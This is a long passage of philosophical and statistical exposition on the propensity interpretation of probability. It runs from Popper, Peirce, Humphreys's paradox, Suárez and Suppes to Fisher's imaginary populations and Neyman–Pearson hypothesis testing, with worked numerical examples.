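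Popper considered another reply, that the probability is 1/6 only because we know which throws are fair. Suppose we know that three throws are fair but not which three. We would then bet on a six at a rate close to 1/4 on every throw, while believing that the probability is 1/6 for three of them. So, Popper argued, "probability" can't mean a reasonable betting rate given all we know. A Keynesian could answer that the probability of a six is 1/6 relative to the information that the die is fair, and slightly below 1/4 relative to what the bettor knows.

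### Whether the argument refutes von Mises

The loaded-die argument refutes Popper's 1934 definition, but von Mises never accepted it. He denied that a single throw has any probability, so he could say that 1/6 belongs to an endless series of throws with the fair die and implies nothing about these three throws.

The argument exposes a gap in von Mises's axioms. Three throws can't change a limiting frequency, either in an infinite sequence or in any infinite part of it that a place selection picks out. An endless series of throws with the loaded die is therefore still a collective after we insert three throws of a fair die. If every thousandth throw were fair, we could detect this by selecting those throws and finding a frequency of 1/6, but the axioms don't exclude a mixture with only three. Von Mises did think of collectives as coming from repetitions of the same process, and Miller notes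 that in 1928 von Mises described probability much as Popper later did, as a disposition of the apparatus. But he officially defined a collective by properties of the sequence alone. As an objection to von Mises, the argument mostly makes explicit a condition that he relied on.

Popper's last step was to move from a frequency that depends on the conditions to a probability that is a property of the conditions. This step is also less secure than he suggested. A city's death rate depends on its drains, but it is a fact about deaths. Von Mises could likewise say that the conditions cause the frequency and that the frequency is the probability. To go beyond his view, we need a reason to want probabilities for single events, and Popper's reason came from physics.

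### Why the tendency belongs to the whole arrangement

Popper pointed out that a coin's tendency to land heads depends on the surface it lands on as well as on the coin. On a tennis court the probability of heads is about 1/2, but in soft sand or mud the coin sometimes comes to rest on its edge, so heads and tails are both less probable. The tendency, unlike the coin's weight, therefore belongs to the coin, the toss and the surface together. Popper compared it to a Newtonian force, which also depends on at least two things.

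The British philosopher Hugh Mellor thought that the disposition belongs to the object rather than to the whole experimental arrangement. We say that salt is soluble, not that salt together with a bucket of water is soluble. Miller replies with the example of a board on which balls bounce down through rows of pins into slots. The slots are the possible results, and they don't exist without the board, so the propensity has to belong to the whole apparatus. This seems right for the board. For a die, which has its faces wherever it is thrown, ordinary language is closer to Mellor's view, but the sand example shows that the surroundings still matter.

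Popper also thought of propensities as possibilities with weights. A possibility without a weight supports no prediction. An earthquake could destroy every house between the 13th parallels tomorrow and no others, and our only reason for predicting that it won't is that we judge this extremely improbable. Suppes (1974), in *Popper's Analysis of Probability in Quantum Mechanics*, thought this unfair to the classical theory, which gets its probabilities for games of chance by counting possibilities, without supposing that any of them tends to realise itself. But he agreed that counting is justified only where there is enough symmetry, which a loaded die lacks.

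Suppes's more serious complaint about the comparison with forces was that Popper gave no laws for propensities comparable to Newton's laws for forces. Newton's theory includes a rule for adding forces and the law that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. Popper also didn't prove that propensities obey the probability calculus, whereas von Mises could prove this for limiting frequencies when there are finitely many outcomes. Popper presented the existence of propensities as a physical, or perhaps metaphysical, hypothesis. Paul Humphreys later argued that propensities don't obey the calculus.

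### The two slits

Popper was especially concerned with the two-slit experiment, one of the puzzles of quantum mechanics. Physicists fire particles one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits and record where each one lands on a screen behind it. Suppose that with only the left slit open, one particle in 1,000 lands on a certain strip of the screen, and that the same is true with only the right slit open. When both are open, quantum mechanics predicts anything from none to four in 1,000, depending on where the strip is, although we might expect two. Experiments confirm the prediction.

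This is puzzling if each particle goes through only one slit. When both slits are open, particles that go through the left one no longer land on some strips of the screen that they could reach when the right one was closed. Some physicists concluded that particles have no definite path, or that the result depends on what an observer knows. Popper wanted to avoid both conclusions. He held that each particle goes through one slit and that the other slit doesn't disturb it. Opening the second slit changes the experimental arrangement, and with it the propensity of every particle to reach each part of the screen.

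Popper described the experiment as something like a crucial test between the frequency and propensity interpretations, and thought it counted against the frequency interpretation. Suppes couldn't see why, with good reason. A frequency theorist can say that opening a slit changes the generating conditions, so the particles belong to a new collective with new frequencies. The loaded-die argument had already required frequency theorists to say something similar. Popper's account is more natural for someone who wants to talk about a single particle, but it doesn't explain how a slit the particle never enters affects where it can land.

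His treatment of another quantum puzzle was more convincing. When physicists measure a particle, the probabilities they assign to its position change abruptly, which they call the reduction of the wave packet. Popper argued that this happens in every probabilistic theory. Suppose a board has four rows of pins, and each pin sends the ball left or right with equal probability. The probability that a ball dropped at the top ends in the rightmost slot is 1/16. If the ball goes left at the first pin, that probability becomes zero, although nothing has travelled from the pin to the slot. The probability changes because we are now considering a different arrangement, in which a ball has just gone left. Suppes thought Popper was right about this.

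### Peirce's would-be

Peirce had already moved from actual frequencies to a disposition. In *Notes on the Doctrine of Chances*, a late commentary on his own earlier work, he withdrew his definition of probability as the number of times an event occurs divided by the number of occasions for it. Nobody can say how many times people will throw a given die. Peirce remarked that he might dissolve it in nitric acid straight after his next throw, which would have no bearing on the probability of a six. For him, the relevant ratio is the one "there would be in the long run", and that run has to be endless.

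Peirce compared a die's "would-be" to a person's habit, which someone can have without exercising it today. In 1957, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite discussed Popper's first paper on propensities and thought that Popper, like Peirce, had found an admirable way to express the frequency theory.

Miller thinks this comparison misses the more important part of Popper's view. Peirce insisted that probability never refers directly to a single event, only to a kind of event on a kind of occasion, and he attributed the would-be to the die. Popper attributed the propensity to the arrangement, and he came to regard the probability of a single result as fundamental. But he wasn't consistent. In some passages he describes a propensity as a tendency to produce certain frequencies if someone repeats the experiment often, which is close to Peirce's view, and in others as a tendency to produce a result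 on a single occasion. At least twice he recommended both views at once.

The difference matters to the man in Peirce's example, who will draw a single card for eternal happiness or misery. He wants to know how strongly this draw tends to produce a red card, and a tendency to produce red cards in the long run helps him no more than a frequency did.

### What a propensity predicts

Rosenthal (2006), in *Karl Popper's Propensity Interpretation of Probability*, argues that neither version explains what probability is. We understand solubility because we know that soluble things dissolve when put in water. But by the laws of large numbers, a fair die lands six about a sixth of the time only with high probability in a long series, or with probability 1 in an endless one. Defining a propensity as a disposition to produce certain frequencies with high probability therefore uses the concept it is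 meant to explain. The same problem arises for a single throw, since a die with a propensity of 1/6 to land six usually lands on another number.

Popper could reply that "propensity" is a basic term of physics and that we learn about propensities by testing hypotheses about them, and Miller defends him in roughly this way. If the trials are independent and the propensity for an outcome is the same each time, then by the law of large numbers the arrangement has an overwhelming propensity to produce, in a long series of trials, a frequency close to that propensity. But Miller concedes that we still need a rule that allows us to ignore some small probabilities. So Popper's 1934 rule is as necessary for propensities as it was for frequencies, and the choice of threshold is no less arbitrary.

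In his later work Popper also used what he called a quasi-Cournot principle. As Vovk points out, this rules out only events whose probability is exactly zero. It can exclude an endless run of heads from a fair coin, but every finite series of tosses has a positive probability, so the principle doesn't help with actual data.

### Propensities of the whole world

At the discussion in 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer said he could see what had the propensity with a die, but not with a horse race. Braithwaite answered that he wouldn't apply the idea to horse races. Popper, who wasn't there, later suggested that a gambler wants to know a horse's propensity to do well in a race against its competitors. But a particular race happens only once, and anything from the weather to what the jockey ate might affect it.

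Popper eventually accepted this implication, and by 1980 he was writing that propensities are properties of the physical situation and, ultimately, of the whole physical world at the time. In *A World of Propensities* (1990), he made them the basis of a new view of causality, which he thought left room for free will. Miller's example is a particular person's propensity to die on 15 March next year, which depends on the person's age and health, the loyalty of friends and much else. Chaos theory shows that very small and distant events can also make a difference.

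This removes the reference class problem for single events, since there is only one complete state of the world at a time. It also changes the propensities we assign to dice. In 1934 Popper thought that a physicist with good enough instruments could predict a throw. If the state of the world at release determines how a die will land, its propensity to land six on that throw is 0 or 1, and the value 1/6 describes only how often six comes up when we repeat throws that are alike in some respects and different in others. Single-case propensities between 0 and 1 exist only if the world is not deterministic. Popper came to believe that it is not, although in 1934 he had dismissed the question as metaphysical.

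A propensity that depends on the complete state of the world is hard to test, because that state never recurs and so no frequency corresponds to the propensity. The philosopher Donald Gillies objected that defining propensities this way turned a scientific theory into a metaphysical one. Miller admits that nobody can test an isolated statement about such a propensity, but he points out that the same is true of velocity at an instant. We test claims about velocity by assuming, for instance, that a body moves uniformly for a while. Similarly, we can assume that the propensity stays constant over many trials, or that it changes according to a model, such as one of how a contagious disease spreads.

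Miller also distinguishes what defines a propensity from what happens to determine it. Everything in the world may be relevant to a propensity by definition, but in a good laboratory only the apparatus makes a difference. He compares this to his annual income, which by definition includes any money he earns abroad, even though in some years he earns it all at home.

This is a fair defence where physicists have a well-tested theory of which circumstances matter, but it doesn't help with the man who may die on 15 March. To estimate his propensity to die that day from the deaths of other people, we have to judge which differences between him and them we can ignore. Keynes had asked frequency theorists to explain this same judgement of relevance.

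## Whether propensities can be probabilities

Popper wavered between two ideas of propensity, and most later philosophers have chosen one of them. A long-run propensity is a tendency of repeatable conditions, such as tossing a certain coin in a certain way, to produce certain frequencies over many repetitions. Gillies defends a long-run theory in *Varieties of propensity* (2000). A single-case propensity is a tendency to produce an outcome on one particular trial, even if nobody ever repeats it. Miller and the American philosophers Ronald Giere and James Fetzer hold single-case theories. Miller thinks such a propensity depends on the complete state of the world at the time, while Fetzer thinks it depends only on the conditions causally relevant to the outcome.

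### What the two theories explain, and how to test them

Gillies can explain the two facts that von Mises took from experience. Frequencies are stable because they approach the value of the propensity, and gambling systems fail because the repetitions are independent. But his theory gives no objective probability for the next toss, or for the one card that Peirce's man will draw, and he treats such probabilities as degrees of belief. Suppes (1987), in *Propensity Representations of Probability*, agrees with Giere that single events are one of the main reasons to give up the frequency theory, and concludes that single-case propensities should be the basic ones.

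In *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, Suárez grants that long-run propensities are easier to test, because we can repeat the experiment and count the outcomes, whereas a single-case propensity of 1/2 is consistent with any series of heads and tails. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because a long-run propensity doesn't exclude any finite series either, unless we identify it with the frequency in an actual finite series. Gillies, like Popper, therefore needs a rule for rejecting hypotheses that make the data very improbable. For example, we might reject a propensity of 1/2 whenever the number of heads falls outside the central range that has a probability of 95%. For 1,000 tosses this range is about 469 to 531, so we would reject the hypothesis if we got 600 heads.

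A single-case theorist can use the same rule but has to assume that the propensity was the same on every toss, because we would also expect 600 heads if it was 0.5 on half the tosses and 0.7 on the others. Gillies doesn't need this assumption, because his propensities belong to repeatable conditions. But he has to decide which tosses count as repetitions of the same conditions, which is the reference class problem again.

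Suárez finds the long-run theory unstable. He reads Gillies as attributing the propensity to the sequence of outcomes, relative to the conditions that generate it, and asks why we need the sequence if the conditions generate the outcomes. He admits that Gillies sometimes attributes the propensity to the conditions instead. If we read Gillies that way, the objection is much weaker, because the sequence only shows the propensity, just as salt shows its solubility by dissolving.

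### Humphreys's paradox

A conditional probability can usually be reversed. If there is a probability that a smoker will get lung cancer, there is usually also a probability that someone with lung cancer has smoked. But smoking tends to produce lung cancer, not the other way around. Salmon made this point in 1979 about a man shot in the head. Being shot gives him a propensity to die, but being dead doesn't give him a propensity to have been shot.

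The problem doesn't depend on the order of events in time. Suárez estimates from ten years of travel that he has a 0.9 probability of flying to North America in the spring and a 0.4 probability of flying there in any season. Spring is a quarter of the year, so the probability that it is spring, given that he flies, is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.4, or about 0.56. The 0.9 may describe a propensity to fly in spring, but the 0.56 doesn't describe a propensity, because his flying does nothing to make it spring.

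These examples show that some probabilities aren't propensities. In 1985 Humphreys went further and derived a contradiction from treating propensities as probabilities. As Humphreys explains in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, it concerns a photon and a half-silvered mirror, which lets some photons through and reflects others. He used letters for the values, but the conflict is easier to see with numbers:

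- Before the photon sets out, it has a propensity of 0.8 to reach the mirror.
- If it reaches the mirror, it has a propensity of 0.5 to pass through.
- If it doesn't reach the mirror, it can't pass through.

If these propensities are probabilities, Bayes's theorem gives

P(reaches | passes) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 1.

We would expect this from counting. Of 1,000 photons, about 800 reach the mirror and about 400 pass through it, and all of those 400 reached it.

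Humphreys then adds the principle that the propensity for an earlier event doesn't depend on whether a later event occurs. The photon's initial propensity to reach the mirror is 0.8, so its propensity to reach the mirror should also be 0.8 given that it passes, and 0.8 given that it doesn't. But of the 600 photons that don't pass, 200 never reach the mirror, so the probability calculus makes the propensity given that the photon doesn't pass 400/600, or about 0.67.

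We can get the contradiction without Bayes's theorem. By the multiplication rule, the probability that the photon both reaches the mirror and passes is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. We can also multiply in the other order, starting with the 0.4 probability that it passes. If the propensity to reach the mirror given that it passes is 0.8, the same joint probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The three numbers in the example just describe the experiment, so the conflict must be between the principle about time and the calculus. In the calculus, if passing through the mirror makes no difference to the probability of reaching it, then reaching it makes no difference to the probability of passing through. A photon that missed the mirror would then have a 0.5 probability of passing through it. The conflict disappears if the photon is certain to reach the mirror, because both calculations then give 1.

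Some philosophers don't share the intuition that the value should stay at 0.8, because they understand conditional propensities differently. Humphreys distinguishes four readings and argues that each conflicts with the probability calculus.

| What the conditional propensity measures | Propensity to reach the mirror, given that the photon passes |
|---|---|
| The initial arrangement's tendency to produce the two events | 1 for defenders of this reading; 0.8 for Humphreys |
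| A tendency that changes as events unfold in order | 0.8 |
| The tendency that exists once the photon has passed | 0 or 1, because the matter is already settled |
| The causal influence of passing on reaching | 0 |

For a photon that has passed, "already settled" must mean a value of 1, which agrees with Bayes's theorem. When the photon doesn't pass, that reading requires a value of 0 or 1, but the calculus gives 0.67.

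### Propensities of the whole arrangement

Miller and C. McCurdy reply that a conditional propensity belongs to the initial arrangement and doesn't link one event to the other. For Miller, it is the propensity of the world to develop into one where the photon reaches the mirror, given that it develops into one where the photon passes. In *Humphrey's paradox and the interpretation of inverse conditional propensities* (1996), McCurdy argues that this propensity is 1 because an apparatus that produces a photon on the far side of the mirror must also produce one that reaches the mirror. This argument gives the value without Bayes's theorem, and it means that Humphreys's principle about time is false.

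Wolfgang Schwarz gives a simpler example in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox*. A die toss has a propensity to produce a two, conditional on producing an even number. We can define this conditional propensity by the usual ratio, which gives 1/3, even though nobody thinks the evenness of the result helps to bring about the two.

Gillies has a long-run version of this reply. Suppose one machine makes 800 frisbees a day, of which 1% are defective, and another makes 200, of which 2% are defective. Someone picks a frisbee at random each day. On the days when it is defective, the first machine will have made it about two-thirds of the time, because that machine makes 8 of the 12 defective frisbees. The conditions therefore have a propensity to produce this frequency, although a defect can't affect which machine made the frisbee. Humphreys objects that this brings back frequencies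 in a reference class, which propensities were supposed to replace. That is a problem for someone who wants single-case propensities, but Gillies doesn't want them.

McCurdy also argued that the photon's reaching the mirror and its passing through share causes in the apparatus. Humphreys answers with the example of a radioactive source inside a spherical detector that misses some of the alpha particles. The source emits particles by pure chance, so no earlier causes make both emission and detection happen. Humphreys concludes that detection leaves the propensity for emission unchanged. But McCurdy's reply doesn't need such shared causes. The detector is shielded from other sources, so the arrangement can't produce a detection without an emission, and that is enough to make the propensity for emission given detection equal to 1.

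Humphreys's other, stronger objection is that this reading makes a conditional propensity a mere ratio of two absolute ones, although propensities were attractive because they describe how physical conditions produce outcomes. He writes that defenders of the reading accept that "there are conditional probabilities but only absolute propensities".

They can accept this. When someone is exposed to influenza, the physical situation changes, and the new situation has its own propensity to produce the illness. Likewise, once the photon has reached the mirror, it has an unconditional propensity of 0.5 to pass. We can describe causal influence by comparing the propensities of different arrangements, and compute the ratios with the probability calculus. This reply removes the contradiction, but it means that many valid conditional probabilities don't measure any tendency of one event to bring about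 another.

*The propensity theory* (2007) takes a related approach, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Pearl distinguishes observing an event from intervening to make it happen. These raise different questions, and each has its own correct answer. If we observe that the photon has passed, we can be certain it reached the mirror. If we instead put a photon on the far side ourselves, we learn nothing about whether the original one reached the mirror, so the probability that it did stays at 0.8.

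### Propensities outside the calculus

Humphreys concludes that propensities don't obey the standard probability calculus, and that the calculus isn't a universal theory of chance. Miller agrees that whether propensities obey it is a question of fact, but thinks they may.

One alternative is to use the mathematician Alfréd Rényi's 1955 axioms, which take conditional probability as basic and let us restrict which events can serve as conditions. If later events can't serve as conditions for earlier ones, there is no propensity to reach the mirror given that the photon passes, and so no contradiction. Suárez considers Rényi's axioms the best way to keep propensities and probabilities identical, but notes that the axioms haven't been widely adopted.

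Anyone who gives up the standard calculus for propensities must also explain why the frequencies they produce still follow it. In a long series of photons, every one that passes through the mirror will have reached it, and the observed frequencies will fit Bayes's theorem. Someone who declares the backward propensity undefined can still apply the theorem to the frequencies, but must call the resulting probabilities something other than propensities.

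### Suárez's three-part view

Suárez keeps the standard calculus and gives up the claim that propensities are probabilities. He distinguishes propensities, chances and frequencies. A propensity is a physical disposition of a system. In a particular arrangement, it gives rise to chances, which are the probabilities of outcomes on a single trial. Frequencies are the proportions we observe, and we use them to test claims about chances.

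His example is a model of an epidemic. A person's physiology and the biology of a virus give the person a propensity to infect others. The chance of infection also depends on surroundings such as crowding and how much people move about, so the same propensity can produce very different chances. Researchers then compare the model with the numbers of people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered.

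For the photon, the relevant dispositions belong to the source and the mirror. They produce a chance of 0.8 that the photon reaches the mirror, and a conditional chance of 1 that it reaches the mirror given that it passes through. The conditional chance obeys Bayes's theorem, but it need not correspond to a backward tendency.

Suárez considers a more modest repair, based on a distinction from Gillies. It would count a probability as a propensity only if it depends on nothing but the repeatable conditions that generate the outcome. The probability of death given a shot in the head might then be a propensity, because the shot is one of those conditions, but the probability of a shot given death would not be. However, Suárez flies to North America in every season, so it is unclear whether spring is one of the conditions that generate his flights. He argues that we could tell only if we already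 knew which propensities produce them.

He also has a positive reason to keep propensities. If a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses, we can explain this by saying that the coin is fair, but a frequency can't explain itself. On his view, propensities explain chances, which in turn explain frequencies.

The separation avoids Humphreys's paradox, but it leaves open what a chance is. Suárez discusses several answers, including the philosopher Elliott Sober's view that nothing makes a statement about chance true beyond the conditions for asserting it within a model. We still don't know what "the probability is 0.8" means. Popper originally intended propensities to provide an interpretation of probability, and Suárez accepts that they don't.

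### Whether the word explains anything

Critics object that a propensity seems to be only a new name for the fact it is meant to explain, as when someone says that a coin lands heads half the time because it has a propensity of 1/2 to land heads. This resembles an explanation in a play by Molière, where a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

This criticism is fair if the answer stops there. But chemists could usefully call salt soluble before they knew how it dissolves, because the word supported predictions about new samples. A claim about propensities is equally useful only if we can learn something from it about how propensities behave, beyond the frequency we started with.

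In 1974 Suppes first demanded a proof that propensities are probabilities. Popper replied with remarks on conditional probability and on evidence that has a probability of zero, but Suppes thought this missed the point. In his view, anyone can declare that propensities are probabilities, but an interesting interpretation needs concepts that aren't already in Kolmogorov's axioms, and a proof that these lead to probabilities. He offered several such proofs in 1987.

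One is about radioactive decay. Suppes divides time into equal periods and starts from comparisons without numbers, such as "this event has at least as great a propensity to occur as that one". He assumes that these comparisons obey some standard axioms, and adds a physical assumption: if an atom hasn't decayed yet, its propensity to decay in the next period is the same as it was in the first. He then proves that we can represent these propensities by probabilities, and that the probability of decay in period n must be

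p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If p is 0.1, the probabilities for the first three periods are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081. The probability that the atom hasn't decayed is about 0.53 after six periods and about 0.48 after seven. We need experiments to find p, but the physical assumption determines the form of the distribution. That assumption could easily have been false, as it is for people, who are more likely to die within a year at 90 than at 30.

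So a hypothesis about a propensity can have content. But the theorem doesn't show that propensities must obey the probability calculus, because the standard axioms already treat comparisons of propensities like comparisons of probabilities. The axioms also allow comparisons involving the propensity of an earlier event given a later one, so someone persuaded by Humphreys would reject at least one axiom. Suppes conceded that this analysis of propensity stays close to the formal analysis of probability.

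His example from psychology is less open to this objection. In Duncan Luce's model of choice, each option has a "response strength", and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength. If three dishes have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, a diner chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the restaurant runs out of the third dish, the other two probabilities become 3/5 and 2/5. The strengths aren't probabilities, since they can be greater than 1, but we can calculate probabilities from them. Suppes thought that propensities in general aren't probabilities but can be used to calculate them, which is close to Suárez's view.

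Suppes's other examples come from classical mechanics and include coins and roulette wheels, whose motion is deterministic. This variety made him doubt that propensity could have a deep general theory. In *Some Further Remarks on Propensity*, he compares propensity with causation, which he thinks also takes too many forms for a single detailed theory. His demand therefore has to be met separately for each kind of system, such as atoms or horse races.

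### Rosenthal's dilemma

Rosenthal's objection to defining propensities by the frequencies they produce applies even if propensities obey the probability calculus. On one of Popper's accounts, an arrangement with a propensity of 1/2 to produce heads would produce heads in about half the cases, or even exactly half, if we repeated the experiment often enough.

A fair coin rarely lands heads in exactly half of a long series of tosses. The probability is only about 2.5% for 1,000 tosses and about 0.8% for 10,000. The coin is much more likely to land heads in about half of them, but even that isn't certain.

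If we explain a coin's propensity of one half by saying that the coin would *probably* land heads about half the time, we use the idea we were trying to explain. Suppose "probably" refers to a second propensity, of strength 0.95, to produce a share of heads close to one half in a series of tosses. That propensity means only that about 95% of such series would *probably* have such a share, and explaining this "probably" by a third propensity raises the same problem.

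Antony Eagle also makes this argument in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability* (2004), and it is probably the strongest of the twenty-one. It is most serious for long-run theories, because they explain propensities by the frequencies they produce. Single-case theorists avoid the dilemma by saying that a propensity is a tendency to produce a single outcome. But they then have to explain how a tendency of 0.8 differs from one of 0.7, since with either value the photon may or may not reach the mirror on any one trial.

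Propensities could still exist despite the dilemma, and a defender can treat "propensity" as a basic term. But then telling someone that an event has a propensity of 0.8 wouldn't teach them what a probability of 0.8 is.

Rosenthal (2010), in *The natural-range conception of probability*, requires an objective interpretation to identify what in the physical world makes a probability statement true. In *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces*, Rosenthal proposes that it is the proportion of possible starting conditions that lead to the outcome, as long as this proportion is about the same in every region of starting conditions that isn't too small.

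A tossed coin starts with a certain speed and rate of spin, and a slight change in either can turn heads into tails. If about half of the starting conditions in each small range of speeds and spin rates lead to heads, the probability of heads is 1/2. This definition doesn't use frequencies or propensities, and it works even if the starting conditions determine how the coin lands.

But to predict that people's tosses will land heads about half the time, we must assume that the tosses' starting conditions aren't concentrated among those that lead to heads. We needed a similar assumption for Poincaré's wheel and Jaynes's straws. If we justify the assumption by saying that such a concentration is improbable, we are using probability again. The definition also doesn't give the photon a probability of 0.5 of passing through the mirror if nothing in its starting conditions determines whether it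 passes.

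## How Fisher and Neyman joined frequencies to chance mechanisms

Statisticians can use probability without deciding whether propensities exist. But besides recording frequencies, they have to suppose that some process produced their data and work out how often that process would give different results if it ran many times.

Suppose a machine tosses a coin in pairs. The first toss of each pair is fair, and the second always lands the same way as the first. In the long run half the tosses land heads, just as with independent tosses of a fair coin. But to get 15 or more heads in 20 tosses, at least 8 of the 10 pairs must land heads, which has a probability of 56/1024, or about 5.5%. For independent tosses the probability is about 2.1%. So we can't use the long-run frequency of heads alone to judge how surprising 15 or more heads would be. Von Mises excluded such sequences with his randomness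 axiom. The British statistician R. A. Fisher and the Polish-American statistician Jerzy Neyman instead made assumptions about the process behind the data.

### Fisher's imaginary population

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described the aim of statistics as reducing data. A thousand measurements are too many to take in, so the statistician replaces them with a few numbers that keep as much of the relevant information as possible. If the measurements follow a normal curve, two numbers are enough, one for the mean and one for the spread.

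Fisher wanted to use these numbers for more than summarising the thousand measurements. He treated the data as a random sample from a hypothetical infinite population and used the sample to estimate the population's parameters. This was part of a wider change that Hand (2015) describes in *From evidence to understanding*. Statisticians had originally summarised facts about states, such as their populations and economic strength, but in the twentieth century they increasingly used data to learn about underlying mechanisms.

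For Fisher, a probability is a proportion in the imaginary population. When we say that a die has a probability of 1/6 of landing five, we mean that exactly one-sixth of an infinite number of throws "with the die in its original condition" would be fives. This doesn't imply that exactly a million of the next six million throws will be fives. Fisher included the condition about the die because real dice wear out. He was therefore a hypothetical frequentist, and many of Hájek's objections to imaginary sequences apply to his population too.

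Fisher also said that the imaginary throws are all the results that the same "matrix of causal conditions" would produce. He didn't use place selections, because he thought that any set of independent measurements is a random sample of what its own causes would produce. The statistician's task is to ask, "Of what population is this a random sample?" If we weigh 50 babies born in one hospital, the causal conditions include where the hospital is and which mothers go there. The weights may be a random sample of what those conditions produce and still be a poor guide to babies elsewhere. So we still have to decide which conditions matter, as Keynes had argued against Venn a year earlier.

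Fisher called choosing a mathematical form for the population the "problem of specification", and left it to the practical statistician's experience. He thought this was safe as long as we can test afterwards how well the chosen population fits the data, and he praised Karl Pearson for providing such a test.

### Neyman's three steps

Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, joked that the first person to discover the facts behind frequentist probability was the first crook to load a die. The crook must have noticed that a die lands on each side with a persistent frequency, and that these frequencies are measurable properties of the die, like its size and weight.

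Neyman thought that much of modern science follows the crook's example, in three steps. People first observe frequencies that seem stable in the long run. They then guess at a "chance mechanism" that would produce these frequencies if it operated repeatedly, and check the guess. Finally, they use the supposed mechanism to deduce rules for adjusting their actions to their observations, to be as successful as possible. In his view, people decide subjectively what counts as success, but work out mathematically which rules achieve it.

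He credited Émile Borel with the idea behind the second step. In 1909 Borel had described the general problem of mathematical statistics as finding a set of urns from which random draws would be very likely to reproduce a given table of observations.

Neyman's main example was Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. When a gardener crosses two hybrid pea plants, each parent passes on either of its two versions of a gene with equal probability. A recessive trait appears only in offspring that get the recessive version from both parents, so its probability is 1/4. Among 400 offspring we expect 100 with this trait, but the laws don't require exactly 100. Scientists needed a rule for deciding how large a difference would count against the laws. Researchers later found that offspring tend to inherit certain genes together, so they had to revise the mechanism. Neyman regarded such revisions as a normal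 part of science.

In *Jerzy Neyman and his Enduring Legacy*, the economist Aris Spanos (2012) considers Neyman's chance mechanisms an advance on Fisher's infinite populations, and attributes this advance to Neyman's experience in fields such as genetics and astronomy. One advantage is that a description of a mechanism can include how each result depends on the one before, as in the machine that tosses in pairs.

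Sometimes experimenters can create the chance mechanism themselves instead of guessing what it is. From the mid-1920s Fisher argued that experimenters should choose at random which subjects get a treatment. Suppose we choose three of six mice at random and expose them to a chemical, and exactly those three get cancer. If the chemical has no effect, the same three mice would have got cancer anyway. There are 20 ways to choose three mice out of six, so the probability of choosing exactly those three is 1/20. We can calculate this without knowing how mice develop cancer, because the only chance mechanism involved is our own random choice.

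Even a mechanism of this kind needs checking. In Whitetop, a five-year American experiment, researchers used a random procedure to choose which suitable days to seed clouds from aircraft. Less rain fell on the seeded days. But Neyman and his colleagues found that in three areas 90 to 180 miles away, less rain had already fallen on those days before the seeding began. Seeding couldn't have caused this, and Neyman thought chance could hardly explain it, so he concluded the random assignment had gone wrong. He wondered whether the crews had called off flights when weather reports warned of storms, which would have removed some of the wettest days from the seeded group.

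Neyman gave probabilities only to quantities that vary by some chance mechanism. Suppose a government surveys a random sample of its farms to estimate their average size on a certain date. The sample's average depends on which farms are drawn, so it has a probability distribution. The true average is a fixed number, so it has none, however little the government knows about it. But in a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients, the true levels vary from patient to patient, and Neyman agreed that their distribution could serve as a prior in Bayes's theorem. The staff don't know that distribution, though, because they have only imperfect measurements of the true levels.

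### A test of a coin

Neyman and the British statistician Egon Pearson published their main theory of testing in 1933. Someone who tests a hypothesis can mistakenly reject it when it is true or fail to reject it when it is false. Neyman and Pearson proposed to set up the test so that the more serious mistake is rejecting a true hypothesis, and to make the probability of that mistake acceptably small. Among the rules that achieve this, they chose the one most likely to reject the hypothesis if it is false. The probability that a test rejects a false hypothesis is called its power.

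Suppose we suspect that a coin favours heads. We assume that the tosses are independent and that the probability of heads is always the same. We decide to toss the coin 20 times and to reject "the coin is fair" if at least 15 tosses land heads. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, which are all equally probable if the coin is fair, and 21,700 of them contain 15 or more heads. The probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true is therefore

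21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021.

If the coin has a probability of 0.7 of landing heads, we add up the probabilities of 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 heads for such a coin:

0.179 + 0.130 + 0.072 + 0.028 + 0.007 + 0.001 ≈ 0.42.

So we would fail to detect a coin with this much bias more than half the time. The power is different for each possible bias:

| Coin's probability of heads | Probability that we reject "the coin is fair" |
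|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.021 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

The numbers on the left describe the coin and the way we toss it, while those on the right describe our procedure when we apply it to such a coin. If we tossed the coin 100 times instead and rejected the hypothesis at 61 or more heads, the first number on the right would be about 0.018 and the third about 0.98, but the coin would be the same. None of these numbers is the probability that our coin is fair.

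Both columns refer to imagined repetitions. For a frequentist, 0.5 is the share of heads in an endless series of tosses, and 0.021 is the share of wrong rejections in an endless series of tests, each with 20 tosses of a fair coin. We can calculate these shares from the model without running the tests, but the calculation may be wrong if the model is wrong. For the machine that tosses in pairs, the true share of wrong rejections is 5.5%.

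Neyman insisted that there is no best test of a hypothesis until we specify the alternatives to it, a point that he and Fisher disputed in the 1930s. If we rejected "the coin is fair" at 5 or fewer heads, we would also reject it 2.1% of the time when it is true, but we would detect a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads only about once in 23,000 tests.

Which error is more serious can depend on a person's interests. In Neyman's example, scientists test whether a food additive causes cancer. The manufacturer may be most anxious to avoid condemning a harmless additive, and so would test the hypothesis that it is harmless. Someone who is going to eat the additive would test the hypothesis that it causes cancer, and would want a very small probability of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis. Neyman also complained that many textbook authors neglected power. An experimenter who sets the probability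 of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis at 0.01 may find that the chance of detecting even a large effect is only 0.02, so the experiment isn't worth doing.

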